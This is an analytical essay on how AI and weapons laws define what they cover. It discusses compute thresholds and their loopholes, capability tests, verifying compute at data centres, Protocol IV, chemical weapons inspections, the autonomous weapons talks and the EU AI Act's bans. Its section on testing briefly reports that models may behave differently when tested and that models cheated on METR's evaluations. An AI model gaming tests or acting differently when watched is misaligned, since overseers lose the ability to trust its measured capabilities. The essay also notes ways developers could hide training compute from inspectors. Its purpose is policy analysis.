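| Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time | Time for 10^25 FLOP to become 10^24 | Needed after two years instead of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 8 months | 27 months | 1.3×10^24 |
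| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months | 1.1×10^24 |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 2.8×10^21 |

The low end barely changes the result. At the high end, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations after two years using less than a three-thousandth of the compute, so a review every two years would come far too late. Barnett, who works at MIRI, which wants a cap on training, does not choose between the estimates but concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a cap and probably restrict research into more efficient training too. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

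The export limit on computers only ever went up, but a FLOP threshold may have to go up or down, depending on its purpose. Legislators have to lower it as training improves if they want to find models with a particular dangerous skill, but raise it as companies spend more on training if they want to single out the few most advanced models. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, but it first has to decide which of these purposes the threshold is for.

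### What training compute leaves out

Developers can also improve a model with computation that doesn't count toward the thresholds. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on a larger model's answers and passes on much of what the larger model learned in a training run that used far more computation.

Suppose the parent model has 400 billion parameters and took 3.6×10^25 FLOP to train. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing a trillion tokens of answers takes 8×10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on those answers takes 6 × (8×10^9) × 10^12, or about 5×10^22 FLOP. Under the European Commission's method, the developer counts both amounts but not the parent's training. The total is 8.5×10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of the EU's threshold.

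Thresholds based on training compute also leave out inference compute, which a finished model uses to reason at length or to attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* compares the EU's threshold, the one in President Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. In its hypothetical example, a capability might need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer.

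Developers can also get round the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding a trained model. These methods all involve some further training, whereas extra inference adds nothing to the training count. Extra inference can also take little compute. A model with 70 billion parameters that reasons for 1.6 million tokens about one question uses roughly 2×10^17 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train it in the earlier example.

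A legislature can't easily fix this by adding inference to the total. The same model may write a hundred tokens for one customer and a million for another, so whether the law covered it would depend on who was using it and for what.

### Small models and ordinary crimes

These gaps matter most if small models can do serious harm. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, took results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that part of this fall may be illusory, because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Smaller models also haven't necessarily had less training, since their developers may have trained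 them on more text.

Puri then estimated how much hardware a criminal or propagandist would need, starting from real cases such as an automated disinformation campaign about Brexit and a business email fraud that cost companies millions of dollars. Puri broke each case into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the work of generating them on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Puri then ran simulations that varied details such as word count or image resolution.

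Nearly all the campaigns could run on one V100 or on Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip. Ten V100s, which cost only thousands of dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate for any campaign. Export controls covered neither chip. Lowering the hardware limits would not solve the problem, because ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation systems needed more computing power than any of the campaigns.

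The study shows that such campaigns need little hardware, but not that they would succeed. Puri assumed that models of this size were good enough and admits that nobody has fully proved it. Some experiments Puri cites make the assumption plausible, including one in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. All the simulated harms are forms of fraud, extortion or deception, so the results reveal little about whether a small model could help someone build a biological weapon. But they are strong evidence against relying on compute to catch systems like the predatory sales chatbot.

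### When models outgrow a test

A capability threshold avoids most of these problems, because testers examine what a model can do regardless of how its developer trained it. But benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023. Researchers released a harder version, MMLU-Pro, in 2024.

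Saturation harms some laws more than others. If a law covers any model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, a test of that skill stays useful even after every new model passes it, because the skill is still dangerous. But a test that nearly all new models pass can't identify the most advanced ones, so a law that covers only those models needs a harder test. The authority must also set a new cut-off, because a score of 80 on the old test has no fixed equivalent on the new one. The US government faced the same task when it moved from MTOPS to weighted teraflops.

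Another weakness of published tests is that developers may train a model on the questions, deliberately or not, and so raise its score without making it more capable. Classified tests, like those under Executive Order 14409, reduce that risk, but outsiders can't tell whether a new test is stricter than the one it replaced. If a legislature names only the skill and lets an agency choose the test, the agency can change which models the law covers without any change to the law's text.

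### When the words stay and the meaning moves

The same thing happens to effect-based clauses, which partly explains why they last. A vague clause rarely goes out of date, because courts and governments can change how they apply it without amending it. In 1911 the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer's agreements setting minimum retail prices automatically broke the Sherman Act, the antitrust statute. The Court overruled that decision in 2007, although the act's phrase "in restraint of trade" hadn't changed. Such agreements are now illegal only if a court finds that they unreasonably restrain competition.

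The 1868 declaration shows that numbers don't entirely prevent this, but they make it easier to see. Anyone with scales can establish that a 43-gram explosive bullet is below the limit, so governments that wanted the bullet had to argue openly that the limit no longer applied. If the declaration had banned "cruel" bullets instead, they could have accepted the same ammunition without admitting that anything had changed.

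Trobec defends reinterpreting old weapons law in response to military needs, as long as the core of the rule survives. But the governments that need the weapon also largely decide what counts as the core. An AI company seeking to release a profitable product would have a similar interest in how a regulator interpreted "significant harm".

Drafters can limit this drift by defining the effect precisely, as they did with permanent blindness in Protocol IV. A government would struggle to argue that visual acuity of 20/200 now means something else. But because the definition is precise, the ban doesn't cover a laser built to blind a driver for ten seconds, even if the car then crashes.

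## Which definitions can be checked, and when

How a law defines what it covers determines what evidence an inspector can use and when that evidence exists. An eye doctor can establish whether a soldier's vision has fallen below 20/200, but only after the soldier has been blinded. Before anyone uses a model, an inspector can learn from a data centre's records how much computation it took to train, but can't tell from that figure whether the model will hurt anybody.

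| Definition | What an inspector would examine | When the evidence exists | How sure the answer would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Injured people, medical or bank records, logs of what the system did | Mostly after the harm; earlier if the design makes the harm predictable | High that someone was hurt; lower that the system caused it |
| Purpose | Design files, internal messages, advertising, features that suit only one use | From the design stage | High if the maker stated the purpose; otherwise an inference |
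| Capability | A finished model's performance on a test | After training, ideally before release | High that the model can do what it did in the test; low that it can do no more |
| Compute | Chips, electricity use, cloud companies' records, training logs | As an estimate before training, as a count during it | High at a site open to inspectors; low if the developer may have hidden sites |

In every row it is easier to prove that a system falls under the definition than to prove that it doesn't. A message telling engineers to look for confused customers would establish the purpose of System A, the predatory sales chatbot, but an inspector who found no such message would have learned little. If none of the chatbot's customers complained, they might be unharmed or too embarrassed to come forward. This kind of evidence is therefore much more useful to an authority that has to prove a violation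 than to a developer that has to prove innocence.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that Protocol IV, the treaty on blinding lasers, has no provisions for verifying compliance. According to Doswald-Beck, ten states at the Vienna negotiations wanted the protocol to prohibit production as well as use. Four opposed this, arguing that a production ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The chair also thought a production ban would need intrusive checks. Austria proposed a much milder article, which would only have obliged states to consult each other about problems in applying the protocol. India strongly supported it, but the delegates ran out of time.

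The treaty therefore bans using or transferring a weapon "specifically designed" to blind, but leaves everyone to work out which weapons those are. An inspector would have to infer a weapon's purpose from documents and from how the engineers had built it, because neither a burned retina nor the beam itself is enough to establish it. A range-finder can also blind, and Doswald-Beck points out that any laser that dazzles people temporarily at one distance will blind them permanently at a shorter one.

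The documents may describe a weapon's uses differently. The manufacturer's fact sheet for the US Army's Laser Countermeasure System listed its primary objective as detecting and jamming enemy optics. The army's legal review of September 1994 did not rule out using the system against eyes. An outsider with no right to demand documents might see only the fact sheet.

When Germany proposed a ban on ordering the use of lasers "for the purpose of blinding a person permanently", some delegates objected that intent is hard to prove. The chair and the ICRC replied that criminal law already requires proof of intent. However, Protocol IV gives nobody the powers a criminal court has to seize papers and question witnesses when the accused is a foreign army. A purpose-based ban is easier to enforce within one country, where officials such as the Texas attorney general can demand information.

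### How chemical inspectors check a purpose

The ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention also depends on purpose, yet it has one of the most developed inspection systems of any arms treaty. Inspectors can check a chemical's purpose indirectly because the quantities have to fit the stated use. Each government collects information from its chemical industry and declares it to the OPCW every year, and international inspectors then visit a selection of sites. In Britain, an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero handles the declarations, inspections and licences, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

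According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 66 states had declared relevant activities for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, and six more had reported none. For 2024, 90 states eventually declared activities, but 21 of them missed the deadline. The organisation planned 200 industrial inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, down from the 241 a year that was normal before the pandemic. It planned 130 of them for plants that make chemicals outside the three schedules, so the checks extend well beyond the listed chemicals. In March 2026, only 131 of 193 member states had laws covering all the basic measures the treaty requires (OPCW, 2026).

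Syria shows what happens when a government lies to inspectors. The OPCW verified the destruction of the chemical weapons Syria declared, but it repeatedly reported that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete, and it spent more than 11 years trying to resolve the discrepancies. The new authorities that took power in December 2024 promised to cooperate. In January 2026, inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone, and said the next day that they had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW has since confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014.

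The inspectors thus had good reason for suspicion years before they could establish what was missing. The declaration didn't match the evidence, but they needed a cooperative government to let them look further. Inspectors also need money, and Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

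### Counting chips and operations

A finished AI model is a file, so copying it leaves no physical stockpile to inspect. The closest equivalent to a chemical stockpile is the collection of chips that trained the model. An inspector could compare a developer's declared training compute with its hardware. However, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that policies in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that no government had set up an independent technical means of checking them. Ansari also rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms that might do so, and the ratings vary widely.

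A check would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number and records who held it from the factory until its destruction. Ansari thinks this needs engineering work but no new research, since so few factories make the chips. The registry would also have to include chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent. They expect further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

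Owners could also move chips after registering them. A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending the chip a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Companies that rent out chips can also provide evidence, because they already record each customer's chip type, hours and power use, mostly for billing. An inspector could use those records in the European Commission's hardware formula to estimate a model's training compute without seeing the model. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, at least when customers aren't trying to disguise it.

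A customer can hide the size of a training run by dividing it among several cloud companies, which would have to compare records to notice. Developers trained the language model BLOOM with 5.8×10^23 FLOP, and in theory they could have presented that as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud company to report it.

A meter on each chip would help with both problems, but nobody has a working prototype that an inspector could trust. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but its engineers intended the counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware, the chip's built-in software. One proposed design adds a second processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Another spreads thousands of tiny locks across the chip, which stop it working when it has used its computation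 allowance. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. On that estimate, a law could not rely on these meters for five and a half to eight years, even if chip-makers started now.

Inspectors can already visit data centres, count the chips, read the electricity meters and compare both with what the developer declared. Confirming what the chips computed is harder. In a proposed method, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks an interval, repeats that part of the training and checks whether it produces the next saved copy. A developer would struggle to invent a training history that passed these spot checks, but researchers still have to make the method secure and efficient enough for large models.

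Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites. They argue that inspectors with constant access, cameras and several independent measurements could prevent violations, and that as a last resort they could have the power shut off. Shutting off the power would enforce a halt to training, but it wouldn't help a regulator determine whether training a model took 9×10^24 or 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

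All these methods also assume that the inspectors know where the chips are. The size of a hidden site affects how hard it is to find and determines how quickly it can pass a threshold. The training time is the threshold divided by the product of the number of chips and the speed each one achieves. The times below assume that an H100 peaks at 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40 percent of that in training. The other columns follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

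| H100s at one site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 9.5 months |

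In one experiment with satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on this single analysis, and that a determined government might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

With that caveat, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP looks checkable, because a developer who wants to train a model quickly would need a building large enough to notice. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest in the treaty proposals, is much harder to check, since a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it in a month. Developers may also be able to split training across several sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

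### What a test can prove

A tester who has the model can check its capabilities directly, but the results can be hard to interpret. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, while failure may mean either that the task is beyond the model or that the tester gave it too little time or poor tools. Models often do better with software that lets them run programs, look things up and retry after a mistake. Someone who stole the model could also retrain it or remove its safeguards, which a tester with access only to the public version can't do. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. A test score therefore shows only the least a model can do.

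Sometimes even that minimum is too high, because the model cheated. The research organisation METR found many such cases when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. This was sensible, but it meant that the independent test relied partly on the developer's word.

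Testers used to be able to estimate the most a model could do by giving it tasks much easier than building a weapon. If it failed, they could reasonably conclude that it couldn't build the weapon. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, argues that this method is becoming unaffordable as models improve. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, which means paying them to attempt it. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million.

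METR already needs longer tasks than it began with. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities in AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

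METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, and both add to the difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results depend on someone's opinion of the work, and a developer could dispute an opinion in court far more easily than a count of solved problems.

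A developer could also argue that the tests measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates implied tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A gap of that size matters a great deal if the law refers to general ability, because the same model could be far above the legal threshold on one measure and below it on another. This isn't a problem if the law names a specific act, such as breaking into a particular kind of network.

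Testers with unusually good access may still disagree with the developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data about how far its models were automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

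Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A court could order a company to hand over the redacted material but would still have to choose between those interpretations.

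Capability tests therefore provide better evidence under some legal rules than under others. If a law prohibits releasing a model that can perform a named dangerous task, a prosecutor can prove the capability by having the model perform the task under controlled conditions. If the law instead requires the developer to show that its model can't do the task, no number of failed attempts will quite prove it. A regulator would have to decide how many attempts are enough, who makes them and with what tools.

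### Closer to the harm, harder to measure early

The evidence that is easiest to get early is also the least directly related to harm. Inspectors can measure computation first. Test scores come later and are more closely related to the harm, but they are less certain. If inspectors wait for an injury, they are too late to prevent it.

The order isn't fixed, however. Computation is easy to measure only at sites that inspectors know about. In 1995 anyone could have verified the purpose of Norinco's portable laser without an inspection and before anyone had fired it, because Norinco stated in its sales leaflet that the laser would injure enemy soldiers' eyes. That evidence was easy to obtain and very closely tied to the harm.

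The laser is an exception because its maker had already chosen how buyers would use it. With a general-purpose model, the user makes that choice later, so the developer's files may not show it. An inspector can therefore check a purpose-based ban early and fairly easily for products with one obvious use, but will learn much less from the design of a model like System B.

Sellers may stop advertising a product's purpose openly once the product is banned. Even before Protocol IV, Doswald-Beck found that published accounts of blinding lasers tended to mention temporary dazzling and leave out permanent blindness. A seller can hide a laser's purpose by calling it a range-finder, but this also makes it harder to find customers who want a blinding laser. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser from the market. Renaming an undressing app wouldn't protect it, because a regulator can run the app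 and see what it does.

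## The talks on banning autonomous weapons by their effects

Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for weapons such as a drone that searches a valley and chooses for itself which tank to strike. Software may be the only difference between that drone and one of the same make whose pilot chooses the target. The EU's AI Act excludes autonomous weapons, and governments have discussed limits on them mainly under the CCW, the treaty to which they added Protocol IV on blinding lasers.

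The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons and held three between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over. In 2021 the CCW's Sixth Review Conference gave the group ten more days of meetings but no mandate to negotiate a treaty, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. In 2023 states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant working out the contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would be binding. From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept those contents in a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds.

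### Why the definition took so long

Weapons can have different degrees of autonomy. A person may pick every target, supervise a machine that picks them, or only switch the machine on. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. A wide definition of autonomous weapons would include these guns, which navies will not give up, but a narrow one may not include any existing weapon. British military doctrine in 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's higher intent, which no weapon could do. In 2018 China proposed a list of defining features that included being impossible to stop and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban on weapons with all those features would have restricted armies very little, since few commanders want a weapon they can't switch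 off.

Whether a weapon learns is a poor dividing line. Engineers can train a drone's recognition software in a laboratory and then freeze it, and the drone will still choose its own targets. Another weapon might go on learning in the field but use what it learns only to steer better.

Delegates also argued over the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the talks, critics objected that lethality is an effect and not a characteristic of a weapon, and that autonomous weapons also injure people and wreck property. The chair kept "lethal" but added that a weapon isn't excluded from the definition just because an army can use it without killing anyone.

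By 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defined autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". An earlier version, which the campaign group Article 36 reproduced in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), had only "select and engage". Adding "identify" narrows the definition, because a weapon now has to perform all three tasks. Another clause closes a loophole by counting a drone as autonomous even if an officer has set its parameters, for example by telling it to look for tanks north of a river.

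The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the definition depended on what a system "is capable of", not on its design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. The negotiators thus chose a capability-based definition over the kind of wording that Protocol IV uses, but neither the December wording nor the chair's explanation gives a test or cut-off for capability.

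The final version also makes an exception for attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide on the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). A homing missile that a soldier fires at a particular tank is presumably outside the definition. In den Bosch said that the target could also be a group, such as a formation that the attackers had identified, but not a class of objects from which the machine chooses. It isn't obvious how this exception fits with a definition based on capability, because a drone that can find targets on its own can still do so when an officer picks the target. The chair told delegates to read the clauses together.

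The American delegation welcomed the result. It said a definition had "long eluded us", partly because the technology was advancing fast and partly because the group had to avoid a definition that was too broad or too narrow.

### Two tiers

So wide a definition makes a total ban unlikely. Many governments instead favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC recommended an influential version in 2021. It asked states to prohibit two groups of weapons:

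- unpredictable ones, meaning those designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects;
- those designed or used to attack people.

For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target, the length, area and scale of an operation, and the situations in which armies may use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also wanted a human supervisor who could step in and switch the weapon off.

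The ICRC defends the second ban in a *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), writing that it "finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which machines could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Soldiers may not shoot an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, so a machine would have to recognise both conditions. The ICRC also expects police forces to adopt such weapons, and armed groups and criminals to obtain them.

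It would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying commuters again by the time a drone reaches it. A warship's status is much less likely to change.

### What each prohibition names

The table sorts the main proposals by what they name. The first four are prohibitions in the December 2025 rolling text, the next three are requirements in the same text, and the last is a ban that the ICRC asked the group to add in August 2026.

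| Proposal | What it names |
|---|---|
| No weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury | Effect |
| No inherently indiscriminate weapons | Effect |
| No use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires | Effect, and whether anyone can foresee it |
| No attacks on civilians or civilian objects | The attacker's choice of target |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" over use and effects | Human control |
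| No significant change by the system to its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | Technical feature and human control |
| A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Technical feature |
| No weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person | Technical feature |

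The prohibitions that name an effect largely restate existing law. A weapon that causes superfluous injury is unlawful whether a soldier or a computer aims it. This made the prohibitions easy for governments that didn't want new law to accept, but it also means they add little. The requirements on human control and technical features would add more, but the rolling text mostly says that states "should" follow them.

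The rule against superfluous injury also fits autonomous weapons poorly, because a bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a machine chose the target. The rule against indiscriminate weapons fits better, because the effects that matter here concern who gets hurt.

The clause on anticipating effects is the most useful of the effect-based prohibitions. It applies "in the circumstances of their use", so an army might lawfully send a drone after warships on the open sea but not send the same drone into a town. Unlike an ordinary rule about harm, it applies before anyone has been hurt. But in practice, the army that wants to use the drone would decide how much uncertainty is too much. Under the rolling text, each state would also be asked to review new weapons for legality, a duty many already have under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

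The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people borrows from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which covers mines designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The proposed ban likewise refers to what triggers the weapon and doesn't mention injury. A drone designed to target tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew. The advantage is that a reviewer could apply the ban by examining what the software is designed to detect, without having to predict what the weapon would do in battle.

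Russia and the United States both argue that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. A purely effect-based rule would allow a weapon that reliably hit fewer civilians than human soldiers do, but the ICRC's ban would still prohibit using it to attack people. The ICRC bases part of its case on a prediction that no such weapon will exist in realistic combat. Better technology could disprove that prediction, but the ICRC's objections about policing and criminal use would remain.

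### What the group deleted

The text lost several provisions before September. Under the December version, states "shall refrain from manufacturing", acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In den Bosch removed that paragraph during the final week. He explained, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The limit to military objectives was already missing from the draft that the ICRC commented on in August.

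In the same comments, the ICRC had called it essential to prohibit weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated. According to the ICRC's later account, as reported by 日本時事新聞, the group failed to agree on specific prohibitions and only confirmed general principles of the law of war. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not adopted. The adopted text therefore contains neither of the two prohibitions the ICRC proposed in 2021.

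The talks achieved more on the regulatory tier. The adopted text calls for a responsible human chain of command and for suitable limits on types of target, duration and area. Armies should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and should guard against biased data and against people trusting the machine too readily. Under the text, responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. France told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report confirmed the two-tier approach. The report does have two tiers, but the upper one contains little that was not already illegal.

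### Whether existing law is enough

At that meeting, which the UN transcribed under the title *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that the law of war fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

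The United States made a more detailed case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document because states could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. The argument for easy revision has some force, because nobody amended the 400-gram limit on explosive bullets when military practice changed, but a government can also drop a non-binding rule when it becomes inconvenient.

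Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. India warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research. China said only that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria wanted a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", and warned that states would otherwise interpret the law in many different ways. The earlier dispute over whether blinding lasers were already illegal supports that worry. Russia is right that existing law covers autonomous weapons, but governments may still disagree about what it forbids.

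Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement.

### The votes and the Review Conference

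The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW's members to move on to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained.

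The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Russia's objections to the rules forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots'* (2026), which The News International carried.

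Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. The United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. The conference's decision, which doesn't use the word "negotiate", gave the expert group ten days a year in 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and endorsed the September text as the starting point. The group must also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol.

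This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the group will now draft the instrument itself and not just its elements. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The ICRC can propose its two prohibitions again when the group meets on 1 March 2027, but they will need the consent of governments that have already rejected them.

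Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. A treaty made without the main military powers could contain both prohibitions, but it would bind only the states that joined. At the September meeting, South Africa, which wants a binding agreement, warned against splitting the talks between forums, as did India and South Korea.

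## The EU AI Act's bans on harmful practices

The autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva are outside the EU's AI Act, because Article 2(3) excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on purpose, so the Act can treat identical programs differently. A company that sells image-recognition software only to armies doesn't have to comply, but it must if it also sells the software to shops. The legislators reasoned that national security is the member states' responsibility under the EU treaties, and that international law is the better framework for AI that uses lethal force.

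Article 5 lists prohibited practices for civilian AI. The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A 2026 amendment added two more, on AI-made intimate images and on child sexual abuse material.

### Which of the original bans depend on harm

| Point | Practice | What an authority must show | What the ban names |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distorted behaviour, and significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it | Technique and effect |
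| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | The same | Effect |
| (c) | Scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits | Detrimental treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | Effect |
| (d) | Predicting that someone will commit a crime | That the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Function and method |
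| (e) | Building facial recognition databases | Untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras | Technique |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions | A workplace or school, and no medical or safety reason | Function and setting |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data | An attempt to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Function |
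| (h) | Live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition | Police use in a public place, outside the listed exceptions | Function, setting and purpose |

The last five bans apply even if nobody is harmed. A company that scrapes millions of photos of faces into a database breaks the law even if nobody searches it. These bans describe what a system does and where it is used, which an inspector can often establish by looking at the product. They are closer to a technical definition than the first three are, but none of them relies on a measurement such as training compute or a test score.

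That makes them easier to apply, but some of the boundaries are hard to justify by harm alone. On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on Article 5 (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its staff, but may use the same software on its customers. The ban also covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It does not apply to a program that searches employees' emails for signs of anger, although the employees might object just as strongly.

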